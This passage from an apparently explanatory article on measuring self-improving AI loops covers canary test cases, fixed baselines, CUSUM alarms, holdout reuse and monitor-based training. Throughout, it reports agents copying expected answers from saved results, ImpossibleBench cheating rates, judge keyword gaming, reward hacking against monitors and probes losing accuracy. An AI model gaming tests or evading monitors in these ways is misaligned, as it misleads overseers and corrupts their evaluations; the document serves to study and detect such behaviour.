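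The fault was obvious to anyone who read the prompt. Rare exploits are harder to find this way. If one accepted edit in 50 contains an exploit, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has only a 33% chance of seeing one. Choosing edits that another side metric has flagged improves the odds, but the reviewer then sees mostly the kinds of fault that metric can detect. Reading some unflagged edits as well can reveal some of what that metric misses.

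Human reviewers also need enough expertise and time. An invented legal citation looks much like a real one, so a reader who does not look it up will probably accept it.

### Test cases that no honest system can pass

Unlike hidden tests, which detect failures that the target misses, an unpassable test case detects passes that should be impossible. Wahi discovered the idea through a mistake in a set of 47 contract cases. One case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases.

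The agents in those runs could browse the file system, and they had found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. In a clean environment without tools, the same agent set-up passed 32 cases, or 68.1%. In all six sets where Wahi compared the two conditions, agents scored 100% in the exploited runs and between 35.3% and 88.9% in the clean ones. Some of the difference may be due to the agents losing their tools, not just their access to the answers.

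Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and calls them canary cases. A perfect score triggers an audit instead of a promotion. The expected answer must be hard to guess, since an agent could pass a yes-or-no question by chance. The case should also stay out of the target metric, or the loop will reward cheating. If the optimiser sees the failed case, it may write the expected answer into the prompt, and the agent could then pass without access to saved results.

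*ImpossibleBench* extends the idea from a single case to a whole benchmark, so it can measure how often an agent cheats. When Zhong and colleagues made tasks impossible by changing one expected result in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of those based on real software problems and 2.9% of those based on shorter programming problems. Running such a benchmark every few rounds could show whether a loop is making its agent more likely to cheat. However, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of short problems, so a loop that edits prompts could change the rate without changing the model.

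Unpassable cases do not detect exploits that work only on passable ones. In another of Wahi's loops, the optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords and made the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts. An agent could also recognise a canary case and fail it on purpose, which would make it look honest on this test. Wahi has not seen this happen.

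## Setting alarms across many rounds and many metrics

Because a side metric can fall by chance, an alarm needs a threshold that ordinary noise rarely crosses. SAHOO sets its threshold using experts' labels. Without labels, the threshold has to be based on the metric's random variation and the smallest loss that matters. Whoever sets the alarm also has to choose which earlier version to compare with.

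### Rolling and fixed baselines

The simplest alarm rule compares each version with the previous one and allows a small loss, such as 1%. If every round loses 1%, the system retains 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its original performance after 50 rounds, and the alarm never goes off. The previous version is a rolling baseline, which declines along with the system. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the version before the loop's first edit, would show a loss of more than 5% by the sixth round.

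Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Each new treatment is only slightly worse than the last, but the latest may be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. Updates alternately lowered sensitivity (the share of ill patients classified correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy patients classified correctly) by 2.5 points, each time raising the other by 1.25. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values.

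*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for self-improvement loops. Its gate accepts an edit if the average score across task categories rises by at least τ and no category falls more than η below a reference level. Suppose there are two categories, η is 5 points and τ is 1 point. An edit that lowers one category by 5 points and raises the other by 7 passes, because the average rises by 1. If the reference is the current version, ten such edits can pass in a row, which lowers the first category by 50 points while the average rises by 10. If the reference is the starting version, the second edit fails. With that reference, no category can fall more than η + 2ε below its starting level, where ε is the largest measurement error, however many edits the loop accepts.

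In simulated loops of 300 decisions, where edits often helped some categories at the expense of others, a category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20 to 58% of runs when edits were compared with the incumbent, and in under 1% when they were compared with the starting version. Hamm and Zhang also had the language model Qwen3-4B rewrite a prompt for six kinds of task over 50 rounds. Without any check on categories, 13 of 30 runs lost more than 20 points in some category at some point, even though the average had risen. The loss had disappeared by the final prompt in all 13, so a test at the end would have missed it. No run that used a fixed reference had such a loss, but neither did any run that used the incumbent, probably because these runs accepted only about four edits each. Using the starting version as the reference reduced the average gain from 44 points to about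 38.

### When a baseline goes stale

A fixed baseline becomes less useful once the system has improved well beyond it. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85% and then falls to 70%, a comparison with the start still shows a 10-point gain, despite the 15-point drop. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. The policy that compared them only with the initial model performed worst and behaved much like one that approved every proposal.

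Also comparing each version with the best earlier one would reveal the slide from 85% to 70%. But luck inflates the best recorded score, just as it inflates an incumbent's. Among 50 equally good versions whose scores have a standard error of one point, the highest score averages about 2.2 points above the true level, so the version with that score needs a new one before it can serve as a baseline.

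A baseline can also go stale because the conditions of measurement change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists users' prompts, retrieval systems, tools and feedback among the things that may shift after deployment. If an agent's search tool starts returning worse results, the newest version will score below the first version's stored score, even if no edit did harm. It is therefore safer to keep the baseline version runnable and score it again alongside the current one. If both scores have dropped, the cause is probably outside the loop.

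Rerunning an old version does not help if the tasks no longer resemble the system's work. The designers then need new tasks, and should score the original version on them too. If they used the current version as the baseline instead, later comparisons would miss every loss so far.

### False alarms across metrics and rounds

Suppose a researcher watches ten independent metrics for 50 rounds and tests each one every round at the 1% level, so an unchanged metric triggers an alarm 1% of the time. If none of the metrics changes, the 500 checks produce five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. If the metrics are correlated, the average is still five, but the false alarms tend to occur together, which makes them look more convincing.

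The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each of the 500 checks has to use a level of 0.01%. This works whether or not the metrics are independent, but a score has to fall 3.7 standard errors below a well-measured baseline to trigger an alarm, compared with 2.3 at the 1% level.

Re-testing often solves this problem with fewer evaluations. The researcher keeps the 1% level, measures any flagged metric again on new tasks, and investigates only if it fails again. An unchanged metric fails both tests 0.01% of the time, the same rate as under Bonferroni, and the 500 checks need only about five re-tests. A real decline must also fail both tests to be investigated, so the re-test should use more tasks than the first test.

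False alarms also become more likely when someone checks an unfinished test repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks significant. With ten evenly spaced checks, a conventional two-sided 5% test has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Tests based on e-values avoid this problem. An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet that has no expected profit if nothing has changed. The stake in ZayxShawn's gate is one example. If nothing has changed, the chance of such a stake *ever* reaching m times its starting value is at most 1/m. This is Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) uses for repeated tests. The researcher can therefore check the stake after every task without exceeding that limit. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the idea to scores that a verifier gives an agent after each action.

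A test that is valid for one comparison does not control errors over a whole run. *SAGE* (2026), for instance, describes a gate whose error limit covers a single pair of candidate and incumbent. The loop reuses its validation tasks at every step, so the error rate for the whole run has no limit.

### Adding up small declines

A slow decline may never produce one alarming score, but it produces many slightly low ones. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds these up. For a metric that should not fall, the rule is

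Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − K), with an alarm when Cₜ > H

Here xₜ is the score in round t, μ₀ is the baseline and C₀ is 0. The allowance K stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and taking the maximum with 0 stops a run of good scores from hiding a later decline. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) explains that K is half the smallest shift the user wants to detect quickly, and that H sets the rate of false alarms. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) notes that this choice of K detects a shift of that size faster than any other with the same false-alarm rate.

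In the following made-up run, the baseline is 80% and true accuracy falls by 0.2 points a round. Each round uses 1,600 new tasks, so the standard error is about one point. K is 0.5 and H is 5.

| Round | Score | 80 − score − 0.5 | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.8 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 80.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 78.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 79.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 78.5 | +1.0 | 2.4 |
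| 7 | 77.8 | +1.7 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 79.4 | +0.1 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 77.9 | +1.6 | 5.8 (alarm) |

Testing each round separately at the 1% level would raise an alarm only if a score fell below 77.7%, so it would miss the decline in all nine rounds. Comparing each score with the previous one would miss it too, because the largest drop, 2.5 points, is less than two standard errors of the difference between two rounds.

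The average number of rounds before an alarm follows from Siegmund's approximation, which *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses to design alarms for radio networks:

rounds ≈ (e^(−2vb) + 2vb − 1) / (2v²), where b = H + 1.166

H, K and the shift are all in standard errors, and v is the shift minus K. With no shift, v is −0.5 and each metric gives a false alarm about every 940 rounds. Ten metrics watched for 50 rounds would therefore give about half a false alarm, instead of five. After a lasting fall of one standard error, v is 0.5 and the alarm comes after about 10 rounds. A test applied to each round separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 52 rounds.

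These figures depend on the baseline being exact. If it came from one round of 1,600 tasks and was a point too high by chance, every later version would look a point worse, and the CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about ten rounds. The baseline should therefore be measured on many more tasks than an ordinary round.

The baseline must also stay fixed. Franck and colleagues observe that researchers who monitor machine-learning models mostly use the average of the current and all past observations as the baseline. In the example, that average falls to 79.0% by round nine, so the running total reaches only 1.5.

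A second running total can detect rises, but it roughly doubles the number of false alarms. For one such chart, the statistics company JMP gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms and about 10 to detect the shift. Rises matter because a failing system does not lower every metric. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's replies stayed coherent but became more alike as it lost accuracy in long conversations. An alarm for falling quality scores would have missed the failure. An alarm for changes in either direction would have detected a change, but not shown whether it was for the worse.

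### How many tasks an alarm needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of tasks on which to score each of two versions. For a one-sided test it becomes

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if the versions face different tasks, and usually positive if they face the same ones. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For 80% power the formula gives:

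| Fall | Level | Correlation | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 78% | 5% | 0 | 5,100 |
| 80% to 78% | 5% | 0.5 | 2,600 |
| 80% to 79% | 5% | 0 | 20,100 |
| 80% to 78% | 0.01% | 0 | 17,200 |

Halving the fall to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. The last row applies the Bonferroni correction for 500 checks, which more than triples that number. Even at the 5% level, ten metrics with 5,100 tasks each would need over 2.5 million task runs in 50 rounds. A CUSUM spreads the tasks needed to detect a fall over several rounds. With 1,600 tasks a round and the settings above, it detects a sudden, lasting fall of two points in about four rounds on average.

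The simplest way to reduce the number of tasks needed is to test both versions on the same ones, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Kotawala found that this typically cut the number of tasks by a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. If the two versions are tested on different tasks, measuring the baseline once on a very large set roughly halves the number needed per round, because almost all the remaining error then comes from the current version.

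The formula treats tasks as independent. Under that assumption, Kotawala found that the benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in a top-ten ranking. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised that number to six.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain when a system learns from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total risk of error over all the tests a loop will ever run.

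The designers first choose a lifetime error budget δ, for example 5%. The loop may screen candidates cheaply, but before it confirms one, it freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, and sets aside part of the budget. One possible share for the k-th confirmation is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to δ even if the loop never ends. The loop then scores both versions on new data and accepts the candidate only if an e-value reaches 1/αₖ. Failed attempts also use up their share, so the threshold rises with each attempt. With a budget of 5%, the e-value has to reach 40 on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. With ZayxShawn's bets, that takes at least 10 wins in a row on the first attempt and 19 on the tenth.

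A candidate that brings no improvement passes attempt k with probability at most αₖ, so the probability that the loop *ever* accepts one is at most the sum of the αₖ, which is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted edit improves the true value of the target metric. This guarantee protects against harmful edits accepted because of noisy scores, but not against omissions in the target or changes in the evaluation data. It also requires that the loop cannot edit the evaluator or the record of its budget.

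In the main numerical experiment, the loop tuned a program that estimates integrals. Across 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, a gate that used only the screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none. The Statistical Gödel Machine also reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening alone, but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test of each candidate also accepted no useless or harmful changes, with fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine and a marginally higher final success rate. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone accepted no such changes.

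In synthetic runs, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% under the ordinary test to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits that had no effect. It also rejected useful edits, so it ended with lower performance than the ordinary test in all four settings.

Wu, Yin and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws and passed. The second gained 0.43 points on the development data but lost 0.02 on new draws, so the loop kept the incumbent. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to test its error rate. The researchers later revised the paper and removed earlier results on other image and game tasks from its list of certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support them.

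A limit on the *share* of bad acceptances is less strict than a limit on the chance of even one. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use such a limit in a gate called TRUST, which can afford weaker evidence after each acceptance. They compared gates on three benchmarks with two language models, for 30 rounds and five random seeds each:

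| Gate | Accepted edits that brought no improvement | Average final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate accepted nothing, and another accepted three edits in all its runs combined. TRUST guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted edits lose 10 points or more, which is much weaker than its results. It also compares each candidate with the incumbent, so it does not limit how much smaller losses add up.

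### Guardrail metrics in product experiments

Internet companies face a similar problem when they test product changes on users. In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music service Spotify. It recommends releasing a change only if:

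- at least one success metric improves significantly;
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test, which shows that any harm is smaller than a margin chosen in advance;
- no metric gets significantly worse;
- no check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups of the wrong size.

For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail.

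The second and third conditions differ because a small experiment may have too little data to detect harm. Suppose a guardrail falls by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1, and the margin is 2. The fall is not significant, so the third condition holds. But the true loss could plausibly be as large as 0.5 + 1.645, or about 2.1 points, so the guardrail fails the non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the margin.

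Guardrails need a different correction from alarms. A change must pass every guardrail, so adding more doesn't make a harmful change more likely to be released, and the significance level can stay the same. But it does make a harmless change more likely to fail at least one. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. To reach 80% power overall with ten guardrails and one success metric, Schultzberg and colleagues require about 98% power for each test, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80% power per test.

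Each experiment compares a change with the current product, so the margin applies anew to every change. Fifty releases that each lose the full 1% that the margin allows would cause the same 40% loss as the rolling baseline, unless the company also compares the product with a much older version.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that update themselves. In its worked example, an update must improve one primary metric by a set margin and pass non-inferiority tests on two protected metrics. Failing either test blocks the update, however much it improves the primary metric. The rule also subtracts an estimate of the evaluator's error from each result, so a high score from a poorly calibrated judge may not be enough.

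## Watching a metric versus optimising it

When a side metric detects a real problem, a team can add the metric to the loop's target, use it only to reject finished versions, or keep it outside the loop and monitor it. Giving the metric more influence over selection helps fix the problem, but it also makes the loop more likely to select versions that score well on the metric without being better.

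### Rejecting failures or training against the test

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, discuss this choice with a simplified example. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose they train each model with a random idea from the list and test it only at the end. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned.

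The developers could instead penalise failure on the test during training. The argument against this assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass, while aligning it takes a large one. Training would then probably make the small change. Nearly every model would pass, but only about 10% would be aligned, the same as with no test. This 10% is a guess about how training behaves, unlike the 50%, which can be calculated from the assumptions.

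Koretz's vocabulary test loses its value in the same way once applicants can learn the 40 words in advance.

Only 18% of models pass, so developers who reject the failures need about 5.6 training runs for each pass. Rejection also achieves little when the test is weak and aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, rejection raises the aligned share to only 2%. Using several tests helps if their errors are independent. Two such tests, each as good as the one in the example, would raise the aligned share from 10% to 90%, but would require about 11 runs per pass.

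A test that rejects finished models is a gate, so it is no longer strictly an auxiliary metric. It puts little optimisation pressure on the test score as long as developers choose the next training idea at random. If they choose it based on which earlier ideas nearly passed, they are optimising for the score, and the pressure is no longer small.

### When training on the test could be better

A published reply to this argument points out that training on a test can change how many models are aligned, as well as how informative the test is. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

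odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

The fraction in brackets is the test's likelihood ratio. It is 9 in the example, and the initial odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are even. Training on the test will usually lower the ratio, but it may raise the initial odds by more:

| Use of the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned before testing | Aligned among those that pass |
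|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for the end | 9 | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Trained on | 2 | 10% | 18% |
| Trained on | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| Trained on | 2 | 50% | 67% |

These figures are made up, and the two sides disagree mainly about which row is realistic. The pessimistic rows describe a model that can already fake a pass when the penalty starts. The optimistic rows are more plausible if the penalty starts while the model is too weak to fake a pass, and if the aims it forms at that stage persist as it becomes more capable. Both could be true at different stages of training, which would favour training on one test early and keeping a different test for the end.

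The calculation in favour of rejection also assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, the same people come up with most of the ideas, so the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do, which still averages 10%. Developers who keep training until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if none of the ideas work, so the chance that the model they keep is aligned falls from 50% to 35%.

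Developers with the budget for only one training run may have to use the model whatever the test result, so the chance that training produces an aligned model matters more to them than the quality of the test. A loop that edits a prompt or a five-minute training script can easily discard candidates, but its proposer usually sees earlier results, so the candidates are far from independent.

### How decisions leak information

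A metric can affect a loop even if no code uses it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) counts checks on when to stop and decisions by a human analyst as ways of reusing held-out data. A researcher who ends a run at the round with the best auxiliary metric reading has selected on that metric. So has one who rolls back a version because the metric fell, or redesigns the loop until the metric looks better.

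An experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows how the effects of many small selections add up. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, then combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

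A calculation reproduces this figure. By luck alone, each chosen attribute has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, or 1.5 standard errors. Over 500 attributes, these add up to about 7.6, compared with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive about 63% of the time.

Coarse and infrequent feedback leaks less. If everything the researcher has learned from a test fits into one of H possible histories, the probability of a misleading result is at most H times as high as with no feedback. The table applies this rule to a test set that should give an accuracy within 3 points of the true value, with 95% probability, for a version chosen after 50 checks:

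| What the researcher learns | Possible histories | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 1 | 2,050 |
| Whether an alarm went off, with at most two alarms | 1,276 | 6,000 |
| Yes or no at every check | 2⁵⁰ | 21,300 |

These are worst-case figures, and ordinary decisions probably use much less of the information. They also apply only if the researcher sees nothing but the alarm. Reading the individual tasks that a version failed would reveal much more.

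### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers many questions about a holdout set while revealing little of it. For each question, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, it returns the training answer.
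3. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

As long as the training and holdout sets agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. The holdout set needed for a given precision grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, Thresholdout makes the reported accuracy less precise. It could be off by up to the threshold, about four points in these experiments.

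A self-optimising loop could treat the gate's tasks as the training set and hidden tasks of the same kind as the holdout set. This would protect against overfitting to particular tasks, but not against a fault that both sets share.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.01 a team can see only about 100 new scores, however many times it submits.

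With n test examples and k submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (ln k / n)^(1/3). With ordinary scoring, an attacker can create an error of order √(k/n). Going from 100 to 1,000 submissions therefore multiplies the error an attacker can create under ordinary scoring by 3.2, but raises the Ladder's worst-case error by about 14%.

The attack needs no knowledge of the subject. A team submits sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that were right more than half the time, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 400 submissions scored on 4,000 labels would make guessing look 57% accurate. Under the Ladder, the team learns only which sets beat all earlier ones. That would be fewer than seven of the 400 on average, so the team would have few sets to combine.

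Blum and Hardt found that the Ladder ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition in nearly the same order as Kaggle's own scoring. They also suggest that reused test sets often stay reliable because an analyst who only checks whether a submission clearly beats the previous best is, in effect, following the Ladder.

Keep-if-better loops partly fit this description, but many show the proposer every score, and their test sets can be tiny. With the 16 reused tasks in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the Ladder's formula gives no useful limit, and luck did inflate the incumbent's score. Running agents in parallel can also increase the amount of test data needed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, for a given error, this amount grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten agents that share their results would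 be like ten accounts, unless they also share a single record of the best score.

### How reused test sets have held up

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the analysis is over, but notes that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. Several studies have looked for the harm expected from this reuse and found less than theory allows.

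*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used collections of labelled images. Models were less accurate on the new sets but ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test images, later gains should have shrunk on the new sets.

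Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Participants saw their public scores throughout, while the final ranking came from data used only once. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers an explanation. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score by luck.

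Results from automated tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined runs that chose a model's settings by validation score. In about 40% of them, the search moved to settings that were at least slightly worse on separate test data than ones it had already found.

These results are reassuring about large test sets and human competitors, but they are weaker evidence about agents that make thousands of attempts, read detailed feedback and can sometimes open the test files. They also mostly concern new data of the same kind as the old, so a metric can hold up in this sense through years of reuse and still leave out something the designers want.

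### A sealed audit that pays the reward

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, examine whether a loop can safely optimise a metric that it cannot see into. A sealed audit is a fixed set of test material that the agent can neither choose, change nor inspect. If E(θ) is the average prediction error of model θ on the audit, the reward for round t is

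rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

The rewards sum to E(θ₀) − E(θ_T), the difference in audit error between the starting and final models, because the intermediate values cancel. The agent can therefore earn a large total only by reducing that error.

A real audit has a limited number of examples, n. Let Δ be the largest difference between measured and true error for any model the agent can reach. The total reward then exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many rounds there are, because only the first and last measurements matter. For N models fixed in advance, with errors between 0 and R, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

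Δ ≤ R√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

The reward has to count losses as well as gains. Suppose a model's error repeatedly goes from 2 to 3 and back to 2. A reward that subtracts losses adds up to zero over each cycle, but one that ignores them gives 1 per cycle, so the agent can accumulate reward by forgetting and relearning the same thing. Anyone who adds up a loop's gains without subtracting its losses makes the same mistake.

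The researchers also simulated an agent that received only audit scores and tried to exploit them. It made 8,000 queries to an audit of 200 examples, and they measured how far the apparent improvement exceeded improvement on new data:

| What the audit released | Excess improvement | Runs above the limit of 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on a new random subset each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
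| Ladder scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score at the end | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The formula for 2Δ gives a limit of 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance, with R at 4.6 and δ at 5%. The agent exceeded this limit because each of its models could instead depend on all the earlier scores. When every score was released, the agent exceeded the limit in all 20 runs if there were 800 examples or fewer, and in none if there were 3,200 or more.

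Mittal and Gupta also used audit rewards to decide which puzzles a model should train on. Of the 32 kinds of puzzle, 8 were pure noise, so choosing at random would have devoted 25% of training to noise. The share was 50.4% with a reward for prediction error and 21.9% with the audit reward, a modest improvement over chance. Final accuracy was 38.7% with the audit reward and 37.6% with random choice.

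In this design, the audit is the target metric. Secrecy and limited feedback protect it, much as they protect AIDE²'s private grade. "Goodhart-resistant" in the title means only that the reward cannot greatly exceed performance on the audit's own kind of material. The paper acknowledges that this result does not guarantee that the audit covers everything its users care about.

### What happened when models trained against monitors

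The strongest recent evidence on optimising a side metric comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks with known loopholes, usually with ten runs per set-up, and used monitors to discourage reward hacking. The monitors included language-model judges and probes that read the model's activations.

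On the main coding task, all unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking. In most runs, simply penalising whatever a monitor flagged did not prevent it. A monitor's accuracy, measured before training, was a poor guide to whether it would work. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, but made their errors at random, did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. This is because a model can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they are consistent.

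In one set-up, the monitor suppressed the hacking, but its readings still drifted. The researchers trained the monitor, a probe, on examples of the exact loophole from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe, no hacking took hold and the readings stayed accurate. In new runs with other random seeds, the probe still suppressed the hacking, but its scores averaged 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they would have been for the same responses using the original model's activations. Judged by the hacking rate alone, both sets of runs succeeded, but in the new runs the probe had become less able to detect any hacking that appeared later.

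Stronger intervention suppressed more hacking but brought more drift in the probes' readings, although the link with drift was weak (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). Light penalties had no effect, while with the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged responses from the training data instead of penalising them avoided this drift, but in some runs the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start.

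Monitors not used in training also became less accurate. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34% for three other judges. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that most of the loss in accuracy carried over. Leaving a judge out of training protects it only if its errors differ from those of the judge used in training. The activation monitor that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested on a later model had an easier task, because nobody had trained that model against it.

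Better-designed interventions worked well in some settings. In a medical chat task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, they lowered the rate of such answers by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, a judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 points, but a probe lowered it by only 9. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. They show that training against a monitor can be worthwhile, but that the monitor's readings after training need an independent check.

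### Audits that also remove the reward

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, describes a similar approach in commercial training. Before training, an agent searched the coding tasks for ways to cheat, such as finding a published solution, and the developers blocked the ones it found. During training, they regularly audited records of the model's work for new forms of reward hacking and repaired the tasks accordingly.

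Another part of the system acts on the model directly. For many coding tasks, a grader compares the model's 16 attempts at the same task. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero. Suppose eight attempts pass the tests and two of those cheated. Before the correction, the average reward is 0.5 and every passing attempt is 0.5 above it, so training makes all eight more likely. After the correction, the average is 0.375. The six honest passes are 0.625 above it and the two cheats are 0.375 below, so training discourages the cheats.

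Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. If this is a share of all the roughly 25,000 attempts in each training step, it could still mean several hundred confirmed hacks per step. More importantly, the share includes only hacks that the audit process confirmed, and the model was trained against those. A low share could mean that hacking was rare, that the remaining hacks were harder to confirm, or both. Because the grader is now used for optimisation as well as monitoring, its own results cannot show which explanation is right. A different detector would provide better evidence if its results were kept out of the reward and away from the people repairing the tasks.

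There are still good reasons to use the grader. Continuing to reward hacks the developers already knew about would have taught the model to repeat them. Separate audits found that versions trained without the grader increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or relaxed checks, while versions trained with it tended to make smaller, more precise changes. The audits tested the whole grading method, including its scores for code quality, so they do not isolate the effect of removing rewards for hacking.

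Repairing a task probably damages an audit less than penalising the model for what the audit finds, because a penalty rewards any change that avoids detection. A repair removes the shortcut for every attempt, honest or dishonest. But it is still a response to the audit, so the shortcuts that remain will increasingly be ones the audit misses.

### What watching alone costs

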